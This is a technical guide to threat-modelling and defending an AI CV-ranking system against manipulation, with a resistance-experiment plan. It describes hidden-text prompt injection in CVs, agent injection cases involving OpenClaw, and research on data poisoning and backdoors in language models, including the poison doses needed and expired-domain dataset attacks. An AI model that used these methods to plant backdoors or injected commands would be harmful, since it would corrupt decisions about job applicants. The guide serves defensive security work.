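- **Availability attacks** stop people from using the system properly. Someone might corrupt so many records that the rankings become useless.
- **Integrity attacks** make the system produce the result that the attacker wants, such as a higher place on the list.
- **Privacy attacks** extract information about the model or its data, including past applicants.
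- **Misuse attacks** get around restrictions that the owner has placed on a generative system. They matter little here because applicants cannot use the model to produce anything for themselves.

The attacker's goal affects which tests are informative. Poisoning aimed at availability usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures because it damages performance overall, but an integrity attack may change the result for only a handful of applicants.

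An attacker's capabilities are what they can control. For predictive systems, these include the training data, the model, its source code, the inputs it receives in use and the ability to query it. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add control over resources that the model reads, such as documents and web pages. A CV is such a resource, because the recruiter is the user and the applicant who wrote it is a third party.

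They also ask whether the attacker controls the labels. Applicants don't, because recruiters decide whom to invite. Poisoning without control of the labels, known as clean-label poisoning, typically takes more examples. The agency with the worthless certificate can't set the labels either, so it chooses CVs that the recruiters will label favourably anyway.

In the list, "testing data control" means changing the inputs to a deployed model, but a reader could mistake it for tampering with the data set used to evaluate the model before release.

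An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from white-box, where they know everything about it, to black-box, where they know little or nothing but may be able to submit inputs and see the results. Grey-box covers everything in between. White-box tests can include knowledge of the defences, so they suit adaptive attacks.

The company should treat a job applicant as a grey-box attacker because its base model is public. An applicant who found out which model it was could download it, test different versions of a CV on it and submit the best one. Attacks developed on one model often work on another, so that CV may also work on the company's system. Without the public model, the applicant would be a black-box attacker with very poor access. Black-box methods often need hundreds of queries, and each query here is a job application answered weeks later by an invitation or a rejection.

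Researchers use labels such as "white-box" inconsistently. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) quotes one paper in which a white-box attacker has the training data and another in which the attacker does not. A threat model is clearer if it lists what the attacker does and doesn't know, for example "the base model and the job description, but not the archive or the hidden-text filter".

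### What MITRE ATLAS adds

The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks, but a company also needs to know which ones people have carried out. ATLAS, a public knowledge base run by the American non-profit MITRE, collects attackers' tactics and techniques, along with mitigations and case studies.

The most useful feature of MITRE ATLAS for ranking attacks is the maturity label it gives each technique, introduced in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). A "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has been used by an attacker in a real incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter techniques by this label and that MITRE updates ATLAS every month.

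The contents are growing quickly, so a company should record which version it used. The September 2025 version had 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. EC-Council, a security-training organisation, has since counted 57 case studies and 170 techniques, probably including sub-techniques.

These events differ widely, though EC-Council describes them as real-world case studies. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS, and gives reasons to discount some of the risk. For instance, academics may have attacked a production system without malice, so it is unclear who else would want to attack it. In other cases, the attack would not achieve a real attacker's goal.

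The labels also describe techniques in general and don't measure how likely each one is in a particular industry. The company could start with realized techniques, then add demonstrated ones wherever its own system has the entry point they require.

### Entry points in the job-application system

The table applies the first three steps to each stage of the lifecycle. The tests are starting points, and most need to run on a copy of the system so that they do not affect real applicants.

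| Stage | Entry point | Who can reach it | Possible harm | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | The upload form that fills the archive | Applicants, agencies and makers of CV templates | The model learns to favour a planted phrase or certificate | Plant marked CVs in a copy of the archive, retrain and measure the effect |
| Labelling | The "invited" or "rejected" field | Recruiters, database staff or an intruder using their accounts | The model undervalues a chosen group | Flip a known number of decisions in a copy and retrain; compare the archive with interview records |
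| Pre-trained model | The download from a public repository | The publisher, an intruder in the publisher's account or someone offering a lookalike | The model arrives with a backdoor | Verify the file's origin and search the model for trigger behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | Training code, settings and outside software libraries | Engineers and the libraries' maintainers | Altered code corrupts a model trained on clean data | Repeat the training in a separate, clean environment and compare the models |
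| Testing | The test CVs, their correct answers and the scoring code | Engineers, and applicants whose CVs enter the test set | An unsafe model passes | Run the test on a deliberately backdoored model and check that it fails |
| Use | New CVs and job descriptions | Applicants and hiring managers | A weak candidate rises, or the model obeys a hidden command | Rank the same CV with and without the manipulation |
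| Feedback | Recruiters' decisions on a list that the model ordered | Applicants whose tricks worked | A successful trick enters the archive as a good example | Follow tampered CVs from the ranking to the archive; compare decisions on a randomly ordered list |
| Retraining | The yearly update of the model | Everyone listed above | A compromised model replaces a sound one | Repeat all the attacks on the new model before switching |

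Applicants can influence five of the eight stages directly (collection, testing, use, feedback and retraining) without breaking an access rule. Password controls and staff permissions help most with the other three.

The pre-trained model should have its own row even if the company guards its archive well, because an attacker who compromises the model does not need access to the company's data. Almost half of the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues said they fine-tuned models from third parties.

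### Tampering with the test set

An attack on the test set corrupts the evidence the company would use to find other attacks. Such an attack can happen without anyone touching the test set directly.

Suppose again that ten of the 10,000 archived applications carry the agency's certificate, and that the engineers set aside a random 20% for testing. About two of the certificate CVs will be in the test set. These come from strong candidates whom the recruiters invited, so a clean model and a backdoored one will both rank them highly, and both rankings will count as correct. To expose the backdoor, the engineers need a weak CV with the certificate. The archive contains none, so they have to write one themselves.

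Deliberate tampering is more likely to come from inside the company. Suppose engineers test 200 CVs with hidden text and the attack succeeds on 40, a rate of 20%. If somebody under pressure to release the system deletes 30 of those 40 as "unrealistic", 10 successes remain among 170 CVs, and the rate falls to about 6% even though the model has not changed.

The company can make this harder by giving a sealed copy of the test set to someone outside the development team, who then calculates the final score. A cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file does, will show whether anyone has altered the set since it was sealed, but not whether it was clean before then. To check that, the company needs test cases from more than one source, including some that its own staff wrote.

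### Attacks on systems in use

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard example of poisoning outside a laboratory. Microsoft released it on Twitter in 2016 and let it learn from conversations with users. According to Vassilev and colleagues, users poisoned it within 24 hours and Microsoft immediately took it offline.

Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter and let later malicious messages through. In another case, somebody submitted many slightly different samples from one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service for sharing and checking suspicious files, which caused it to misclassify that family.

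All three systems kept updating themselves with material from outsiders. The job-application company retrains only once a year, which gives its engineers time to inspect new data. But if they miss hostile data, its effect could last until the next retraining.

Criminals have also used evasion to commit financial fraud. In the second half of 2020, the American identity-checking service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks that several states used for unemployment benefits, by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of others. The figure does not include how many attempts succeeded. In 2022, federal prosecutors said that a man from New Jersey had got fake driving licences verified by wearing wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

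Zhang and colleagues found hidden text in real CVs, which shows that applicants already use this entry point. This is the closest recent evidence for the company.

### Demonstrations by researchers

Other well-known cases were demonstrations by researchers, who evaded Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection. Palo Alto Networks reported similar results against detectors for malicious network traffic. Vassilev and colleagues state that these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild.

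The same caution applies to several incidents from early 2026 involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer without continuous supervision. MITRE (2026) investigated four cases dated between 25 January and 3 February, all of them the work of security researchers. Two relied on adversarial data:

- On 26 January, researchers showed that a downloadable add-on with a hidden malicious prompt could run code of the attacker's choice on the user's machine. They also exploited weaknesses in the add-on registry's interface, and the add-on passed 4,000 downloads within an hour, which made it look trustworthy.
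- On 3 February, researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer showed that instructions in a web page could make the agent run a script. The script then planted lasting instructions that let an attacker send further commands.

The add-on case is a warning for a company that picks its base model from a public repository, because a high download count is weak evidence that a file is safe. The same kind of injection would do far less damage in the company's ranking model, because that model cannot run programs.

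MITRE's report on OpenClaw labels prompt injection "demonstrated" and supply-chain compromise of AI software "realized". For recruitment, "demonstrated" looks too cautious, because Zhang and colleagues found explicit commands in real CVs.

### Whether real attackers need sophisticated methods

Much of the research on evasion uses gradients. A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would affect the model's error, so an attacker can use it to search for the most damaging change. Computing a gradient normally requires access to the model's parameters, and critics doubt that real attackers use this method.

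Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from gradient-based attacks. They then examined web pages that a security company's phishing detector could not classify confidently in July 2022. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the rest, the attackers had used old tricks such as cropping, masking or blurring images. Their slides give the number of uncertain pages as 9,000, but Vassilev and colleagues give 4,600 for what appears to be the same study.

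*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a more recent paper on network intrusion detection, likewise states that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. It describes simple changes made without any knowledge of the model as more practical for attackers.

Attackers can also use knowledge of the subject in place of machine-learning expertise. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were the last of the leading teams to submit a solution. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries leaves out much of what an attack requires, especially people's time.

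Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) make a related criticism of how researchers define the attacker in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly, within a set limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would have to keep the change imperceptible, and found no compelling example.

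Their best-known example is a stop sign. An attacker could calculate a subtle pattern of marks that makes a self-driving car misread the sign, but it would be easier to knock the sign over or put a bag on it. A job applicant has similar freedom, and can write the whole CV rather than change a few words in an existing one, provided the CV does not make the recruiter suspicious and the applicant can get through an interview.

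These criticisms are persuasive about what attackers usually do, but the evidence that they never use optimised attacks is weaker. The phishing study covered only pages that had left the detector uncertain, so it could have missed optimised attacks that made the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients, although no one can yet prove it.

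An attacker can also get some of the benefit without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could make random changes, keep whichever works best and repeat. An applicant with a copy of the base model could do this with different wordings of a CV.

The main argument for worst-case testing is that it can cover many cheap tricks at once. Let S be the set of changes allowed in the test and T a set of cheap tricks. With err(x, δ) again equal to 1 for a misranking and 0 otherwise:

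if T is contained in S, then the maximum of err over T ≤ the maximum of err over S

If no change in S can fool the system, no trick in T can either, however the attacker finds it. But the inequality does not cover tricks outside S. A company that tests every replacement of up to five words with synonyms does not learn whether an applicant could fool the system by adding forty skills in white type. To test that, it would have to widen S to include invisible additions, which would make the test harder to run.

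Even inside S, a search usually finds only an approximate worst case, so a failed search does not prove that no successful attack exists. Gilmer and colleagues cite work showing that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their inventors reported. They recommend checking whether a stronger attacker appears to do worse than a weaker one. If a search with full knowledge of the ranking model succeeds less often than random rewording, the search is faulty, because the stronger attacker could have used random rewording too.

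### Ranking the attacks and choosing tests

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that threat models should take account of costs on both sides. As a rough rule, an attack is worth attempting when

p · B > C

where p is the chance of success, B is the benefit to the attacker and C is the cost, including effort and the risk of being caught. The company will rarely know these values precisely, but a comparison can still put the attacks in a sensible order.

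Hidden text comes first because it takes minutes, requires no technical skill and already occurs in real CVs. The agency's certificate comes next because it takes a year to establish but can then benefit many candidates.

The priority of a tampered base model is harder to judge. There is little evidence that anyone targets recruitment systems this way, but one bad download would affect every ranking. Checking the file's origin takes little effort, so the company should do it whatever the exact probability of tampering. Searching the model for an unknown backdoor takes much more, and how much of it to do should depend on how far the engineers trust the source.

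Using gradients to optimise a CV's wording is one of the less likely attacks. It may still be worth testing, since the engineers have the model's parameters and can automate the search. The optimised wording would be a tougher test of how the model handles rewording than a few examples written by hand.

The ranking depends on the system's design. For example, if the company began showing applicants their scores immediately, an applicant could try hundreds of versions of a CV in an afternoon, and black-box search would move from near the bottom of the list to near the top.

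## Controlling training data and downloaded models

The job-application company cannot keep strangers out of its training data, because applicants write most of it. It can still control which applications the model learns from and how much each one influences it. How strict those controls need to be depends on how poisoning works and how few planted items an attacker needs.

### How poisoning works

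In a poisoning attack, the attacker supplies a few training items and the company does the rest. Its training procedure fits one model to all the data, honest and planted, and the fitted model has the property that the attacker wanted. This is an optimisation problem on two levels, because the attacker picks items according to what the company's training will make of them:

attacker: choose P to maximise A( θ*(P) ), where P contains at most k items

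company: θ*(P) = the θ that minimises the sum of L( f(x; θ), y ) over every (x, y) in D and P

Here D is the clean part of the archive, P is the set of planted items, and k is the largest number of items the attacker can plant. As before, f(x; θ) is the model's prediction for application x, y is the recruiters' decision, and the loss L measures the gap between the two. Training produces the parameters θ*(P) when the archive includes P, and A measures how useful the resulting model is to the attacker.

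Nobody can solve this exactly for a large language model, because evaluating each candidate P would take a full training run. Attackers rely on a good guess instead, as the agency with the worthless certificate did. Testers also have to guess, so the harm they measure with their own planted CVs is a lower limit on the harm a better choice of P could cause.

The definition of A depends on the attacker's aim:

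- In an attack on **overall accuracy**, A is the average loss on ordinary applications.
- In a **targeted attack**, A is 1 if one particular application gets the result that the attacker wants, and 0 otherwise.
- In a **backdoor attack**, A is the share of applications with the trigger that get the wanted result. The attacker also needs the loss on ordinary applications to stay about as low as it would be without P.

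Damage to overall accuracy depends on the planted share of the data, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, call ε. Training then minimises a mixture of two losses, (1 − ε) · L_honest + ε · L_planted. In the simplest case, with small ε, the best parameters move by about

−ε · H⁻¹ · g

where g measures how hard the planted data pull on the parameters, and H is the curvature of the honest loss, meaning how steeply it rises as the parameters leave their best values. The resulting loss of quality grows with ε², so halving the planted share would cut the damage to a quarter.

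Real language models did not follow this rule exactly. When Halder and colleagues trained models on partly corrupted text, the damage grew as a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. They suggest this is because rare examples carry much of the information in the data. Whether or not the rule holds exactly, an attacker who wants to ruin a model for everyone has to supply a substantial share of its training data.

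The curvature term, H, also suggests why backdoors need fewer poisoned examples, though it doesn't prove it. H is large where thousands of honest CVs provide evidence, such as on the value of five years' experience, but close to zero for a certificate that no honest CV mentions.

### How little data is enough

For a long time, most researchers assumed that an attacker could tamper with training data and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on data sets that consist of lists of web addresses, such as LAION-400M, which points to about 400 million captioned images. Some of the listed domains have expired, so a stranger can buy them and change what later users download. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M.

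To measure the effect, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The attack changed how the model classified the targeted picture in 60% of cases. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the domain attack. They also estimated that carefully timed edits could have entered 6.5% of the articles in an official snapshot of the English Wikipedia before moderators reverted them, although editing limits and bans would make that many unlikely.

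A small amount of medical misinformation can also corrupt a language model. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of training text. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) with false medical claims made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the benchmarks developers routinely use for medical models. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes a vaccine experiment in which 2,000 generated articles, costing US$5, raised the amount of harmful content by 4.8%.

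Until 2025, researchers usually stated the amount of poisoned data an attack needs as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training data was enough for three of four attacks to survive later training, and that 0.001% was enough for the simplest. If attacks needed a fixed percentage, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to supply more poisoned text.

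In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents to compromise a larger model trained on more text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents the backdoor worked at every model size, but with 100 it did not. The results with 250 documents were similar across sizes, even though those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

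Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments are closer to the company's situation. They trained an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data.

Some attacks need more than 250 documents, however. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a harder behaviour: making a model that operates a computer run a malicious command, even after three further stages of clean training. With 250 documents, the attack failed at all three model sizes tested. With 2,500, a model with 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly half a million documents,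 the share was 92.7% for a trigger that occurs naturally in file names and 10.5% for a rare string.

The results for the smaller doses come from single training runs and are erratic. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. Even at the 0.1% dose, success rates across three runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20%. These results do not support a precise threshold for this kind of behaviour, as either a count or a percentage.

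It is also unclear whether later training cleans a poisoned model. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite for a milder effect, a preference for one named entity over another, planted through public discussions. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the shift, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%.

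A backdoor in the downloaded model may or may not survive the company's own fine-tuning, but poison in the archive enters at the last stage of training, so no later stage would remove it. A small amount of poison may be enough. In *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning at the fine-tuning stage, ten poisoned examples were enough to bias a model's answers on one task, with almost no effect on other tasks. In one experiment, the ten examples contained only seven different years, but 82% of the models' answers of the planted type were years that never appeared in the poison, so an engineer who searched the training data for those answers would not find most of them.

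### Why a percentage makes a poor pass mark

Suppose the company decides that at most 0.1% of its archive may be hostile, and checks this by having someone read 300 records chosen at random. If an archive of n records contains k planted ones and the reader checks m, the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − m/n)^k

The table shows what happens to the limit and to the check as the archive grows, for an attacker who plants ten records.

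| Records in the archive | Hostile records allowed by a 0.1% limit | Chance that reading 300 records finds one of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

If an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned items whatever the size of the archive, a limit set as a fixed percentage becomes more lenient each year as the archive grows. In the largest archive, the limit would allow four times as many poisoned items as Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor.

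The number of records an attacker could plausibly plant, taken from the threat model, is a better basis for a pass mark. If one agency could plausibly place 50 CVs in the archive, the company can require that 50 planted CVs do not give CVs containing the trigger a noticeable advantage, and test at higher numbers to see where the system fails. A separate percentage limit still makes sense for attacks on overall accuracy, because the damage from those attacks depends on the share of the data that is poisoned.

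If a backdoor needs 250 documents and a filter removes 90% of hostile ones, the attacker has to submit 2,500. A filter that removes 99% raises this to 25,000. Neither number is much of an obstacle on the open web, where 2,000 articles cost $5, and Hu and colleagues conclude that filters there need to catch nearly all hostile documents. In recruitment, every CV needs a plausible applicant behind it, so a filter that catches 90% of hostile CVs could leave a small agency unable to carry out the attack.

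NSA's *AI Data Security*, which American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies published jointly in May 2025, recommends adding clean training data so that it outnumbers the poisoned samples and the model "forgets" them. That advice fits poorly with this evidence. Five months later, Souly and colleagues reported that a hundredfold increase in clean data barely weakened their fine-tuning attack. They did find that a backdoor slowly faded when training continued on clean data alone, but that finding doesn't apply to an archive where planted records stay mixed in with genuine ones.

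### Vetting sources and recording provenance

The rest of the joint guidance is sounder. The NSA and its partners begin by advising organisations to use authoritative data sources where possible, log the path that data take through the system, and keep the log in a signed database where entries can be added but not altered.

In the ranking system, such a provenance record could contain the following for each application:

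- the date, the account that uploaded the file and the agency, if there was one;
- a hash of the original file and the version of the software that extracted its text;
- the recruiter who made the decision, and the place in the ranking that the recruiter saw.

This would expose a record with no matching upload, such as one that an intruder wrote directly into the archive. It also helps after an attack, because an engineer who finds one CV with the worthless certificate can look up everything else from the same agency. But knowing where a CV came from doesn't show whether it is honest, and the agency's CVs would have complete and accurate provenance.

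The records should not contain the CVs themselves. Applicants may ask the company to delete their data, which would be difficult if the text were in a log that nobody can alter.

NSA and its partners want developers of downloaded models to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, and they advise caution about models without this assurance. Such a certificate does not cover compromises the developer is unaware of, and the publisher of a free model is unlikely to sign one for a single employer. It is more realistic to prefer developers who publish their data sources.

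Those sources are hard to judge. The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* sorts the 22 parts of The Pile by how easily a member of the public could insert misinformation, and counts seven as vulnerable. It classes Wikipedia as stable because it has active moderators, but Carlini and colleagues had estimated that edits could get past those moderators into 6.5% of articles.

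### Hashes, signatures and access

If the publisher of a file releases its hash, anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and compare the two. Carlini and colleagues proposed this as a defence against attackers who buy expired domains, and the publishers of six data sets have since added hashes of their images.

The check can discard a lot of usable data when files change for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one data set from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the other 1.8 million, but a strict check would discard them all. The company doesn't have this problem, because it stores its own copies of the CVs and has no reason to alter them.

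Checking a downloaded model against a hash on the same web page gives little protection, because an attacker who can replace the model can probably replace the hash too. A digital signature is stronger. The publisher uses a secret key to create a signature from the hash, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. Engineers still have to make sure that the public key belongs to the right publisher, because someone offering a lookalike model can validly sign it with their own key. They should also lock the model to the exact version they tested, so that an automatic update cannot replace it.

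Like hashes, signatures do not detect tampering that happened before they were created. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned text and then signs it, the signature will still verify.

Inside the company, signatures work best together with access control. The NSA and its partners recommend that whoever changes a data set sign the new version. They also advise developers to stop a training run if the database fails its certificate check. The company could let recruiters add decisions but not edit old ones, so that every correction becomes a new signed entry. Engineers could train from a read-only copy.

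This would stop an outsider or a single curious employee from quietly changing "invited" to "rejected" for graduates of one university, but it would not stop a recruiter from rejecting those graduates. It also does nothing about applicants, who need no special access.

### Filtering the contents

Hostile items from permitted sources can only be found by checking their contents. NSA and its partners recommend using software to look for statistically unusual items before training, and searching for duplicates and near-copies. A duplicate search is well suited to finding CV templates with hidden text, because the same forty skills appear in every applicant's file, even if the applicants have no connection with one another.

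To find the agency's certificate, an engineer could search for rare phrases that nearly always go with an invitation. If recruiters invite 10% of applicants and the certificate is unrelated to candidates' quality, the probability that all ten people who listed it would be invited is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The search would certainly flag the certificate, but it would also flag a difficult and respected qualification that only strong candidates hold, so somebody still has to find out who issues the certificate and what it takes to earn one.

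Filters miss poisoned data that looks ordinary. The most effective poisoned documents in the study by Hu and colleagues read like routine technical notes, and one of the triggers was a common word in a file path. An attacker who can guess the filter's rules can also write documents that pass them.

A strict filter can make a model less fair. People who change careers, return after a long break or trained abroad have unusual CVs, and if the filter removes these from the training data, the model may rank such applicants badly. Carlini and colleagues quote a similar warning that careless filtering of web data tends to erase the experiences of marginalised groups.

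### Auditing the labels

In a label audit, a second recruiter judges a sample of old applications without seeing the first decision or the candidate's place in the ranking. The second recruiter should read each application as it appears on screen, so that hidden text cannot influence the result. Frequent disagreement about one group of candidates, or about one colleague's decisions, is a reason to investigate.

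The choice of sample matters more than its size. Suppose the archive of 10,000 includes 200 graduates of a certain university, and an insider has reversed the decisions on 40 of them. A random sample of 300 would contain about six of these graduates and only one or two reversed decisions, too few to stand out from honest disagreement. If the reviewer drew 100 graduates of that university, about 20 would have reversed decisions. The company cannot audit every group this closely, but it can rotate through the likely targets without announcing which comes next.

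Alber and colleagues checked medical models' statements against a database of established medical relationships, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Recruiters have no comparable database of who deserves an interview, so an audit can only compare one person's judgement with another's. An audit is also useless against the certificate, because the agency's candidates were strong and the second recruiter would invite them too.

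### Limiting any one contributor

Since poisoning depends on how many items are planted, the company can cap how many it accepts from one source. If it trains on at most five applications a year from any agency, an agency would need two years or the help of a second agency to get ten certificate CVs into the archive. The cap also guards against an unintentional problem, in which the model learns the biggest agency's house style instead of what makes a good candidate.

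The joint guidance also advises developers who use web data to trust an item only if it appears on many different sites. The company could similarly remove a certificate from the training text until it has appeared in applications from several unconnected sources. This would exclude the worthless certificate, along with a few real but obscure ones.

Both rules depend on knowing who is behind an application. Registering a second agency takes longer than creating a second email address, so limits on agencies are probably more dependable than limits on individuals.

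### A guarantee from partition and vote

Unlike the controls described so far, one defence can guarantee, under certain conditions, that a given number of planted records will have no effect. The engineers divide the archive into separate slices, train one model on each slice, and combine the models' predictions by vote.

Suppose there are 1,000 slices. A fixed rule, such as a calculation on the application's text, assigns each application to exactly one of them. For a new candidate, 600 models vote to invite and 400 to reject. An inserted record lands in one slice, so it can affect only the model trained on that slice, and at worst it turns one "invite" into a "reject". After k insertions the vote is at least

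600 − k for inviting, and at most 400 + k for rejecting

Inviting still wins as long as 600 − k is greater than 400 + k, that is, when k is less than 100. Fewer than 100 inserted records therefore cannot change the result, whatever they contain. In general, the result cannot change if the number of inserted records is less than half the gap between the two vote counts.

The company needs to rank candidates, which it can do by their number of "invite" votes. If one candidate has 700 votes and another has 600, each inserted record could at worst take a vote from the first and give one to the second, narrowing the gap by two. Fewer than 50 insertions therefore cannot change the order.

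NSA and its partners recommend a looser version of this idea, which is to combine several distinct models so that poisoned data affects only some of them. Their version doesn't include the strict separation of data that the proof depends on.

That separation is easy to break:

- If the rule for assigning applications depends on the rest of the archive, such as their order in a list, one insertion could move many records to different slices.
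- If an attacker alters the text of an existing record, the record may leave one slice and enter another. One change then affects two models, and the guarantee covers only half as many changes.
- If all 1,000 models start from the same downloaded base model, a backdoor in it could swing every vote at once. The guarantee covers the archive and nothing else.

Hidden text in a new CV is also outside the guarantee, since all the models read the same tampered file.

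The main drawback is lower accuracy. With 10,000 applications and 1,000 slices, each model learns from only ten applications. If recruiters invite 10% of applicants, about a third of the slices would contain no invited candidate. With 50 slices, each model would have a more useful 200 applications, but even a unanimous vote would withstand only 24 insertions, which is enough to protect the company against an agency that plants ten CVs but doesn't guarantee protection against one that plants fifty.

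The company also needs more computing resources, mostly after training. Each application is still used to train only one model, so the training work need not grow much. But the company has to store 1,000 models and run all of them on every new CV. With 5,000 applications a year, that is five million model runs, or about 58 days of machine time if each run takes one second.

The company would do better to assign whole contributors, rather than single applications, to slices. If every CV from an agency goes into the same slice, that agency can change only one vote, however many candidates it sends. With 50 slices and a vote of 40 to 10, the result would survive any attack by fewer than 15 agencies, provided no hostile firm submits CVs under several agency names.

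### The yearly retraining

The controls have to run every year. NSA and its partners call for repeating validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and for cleaning the data before every training run.

Long before retraining, the system should hash each CV and record its source at upload, and record each decision when a recruiter makes it. Reconstructing this information a year later from emails and memory would leave genuine records as uncertain as an attacker's.

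The company should then wait before using the new records. Carlini and colleagues suggested a similar delay for Wikipedia, with the publisher holding each snapshot while moderators correct it. They estimated that giving moderators a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism they catch from 50% to 90%. In recruitment, the delay lets the company add interview results to the records before training. An applicant who got an interview by listing forty invisible skills on their CV will often do badly in person, and the result turns the padded CV into an example of a candidate who looked better than they were.

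After the delay, the engineers can freeze a copy of the archive, remove duplicates, investigate unusual phrases, apply the caps and send a sample to the label auditors. They should record what they removed and why, so they can correct a filter that rejects mostly foreign qualifications. They then test the retrained model for poisoning before it replaces the old one.

Comparing the new year's applications with earlier ones is useful, but the results are easy to misread. According to the joint guidance, slow changes are more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest an attack. The agency's certificate would appear in only a few CVs a year, so it could pass for natural drift. A legitimate change, such as a new degree programme at a local university, could look abrupt because the company examines the archive only once a year.

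Planted records also accumulate. The company trains on applications from several past years, so a hostile CV that gets through once is used in every retraining until somebody removes it. An agency that plants ten a year has fifty in the archive after five years. When the engineers find a group of planted records, they should delete it from every year's data and train again from the verified base model, because continuing from last year's model could preserve the backdoor even after the records that created it are deleted.

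## Testing a trained model for poisoning

Some planted records will get past the controls on data and downloads, so the engineers also have to test the model that comes out of training. An accuracy test is little help, because a backdoored model can match a clean one on every normal test item. If the trigger occurs in one input in a million, the probability that 10,000 random test inputs contain it even once is

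1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

If the trigger did turn up, the tester would see one strange ranking among 10,000 and probably put it down to ordinary error.

Two other tests are more useful. A detection test checks whether this particular model is poisoned, so the testers have to search for a trigger they don't know. A resistance test measures how much poison the training process can withstand, using poison the testers plant themselves. The company needs both, because a process that resists 50 planted CVs could still produce a poisoned model if the base model already contained a backdoor, and a clean scan of this year's model gives little information about next year's data.

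### A resistance experiment for the ranking system

The engineers insert harmless markers into copies of the archive, retrain the model on each copy and measure how strongly it reacts to the marker. Researchers often use harmless backdoors in this way. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), for example, the triggers only made language models continue English text in French or German. For the ranking system, a suitable marker is an invented certificate whose name appears nowhere in the archive. The experiment could run as follows:

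1. **Choose the doses.** The threat model suggests that an agency could place between ten and fifty CVs in an archive of 10,000. Doses of 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 250 cover that range and go well beyond it, to show where the system fails.
2. **Plant the marker in two ways.** In one set of copies, the engineers add the certificate to CVs that recruiters invited, which is all an agency can arrange. In the other, they add it to rejected CVs and change the decisions to "invited", as an insider could.
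3. **Repeat each dose five times**, with a new certificate name, different CVs and a different random seed each time. The two sets can share the zero dose, so this takes 65 training runs. If one run takes an hour, one machine can finish in under three days.
4. **Add controls.** One is a certificate that appears in no copy of the archive, because a weak CV may gain a little from any certificate. Another is a decoy planted on invited and rejected CVs in their usual proportions, which shows whether the model favours every name it has seen before. A third is a very large dose, such as 1,000, which ought to work. If it doesn't, the experiment itself is probably faulty.
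5. **Measure two things.** For attack success, the engineers take 200 weak CVs that the model has never seen, add the certificate to each, and count how many rise into the range that gets interviews. For clean accuracy, they use ordinary applications without the marker.

The filters and caps on contributors should be running during the experiment, and the people who operate them should not know the certificate names. The engineers can then repeat a few doses with the filters off to see how much protection the filters add. Afterwards they should delete the marked copies so that no marker enters the real archive.

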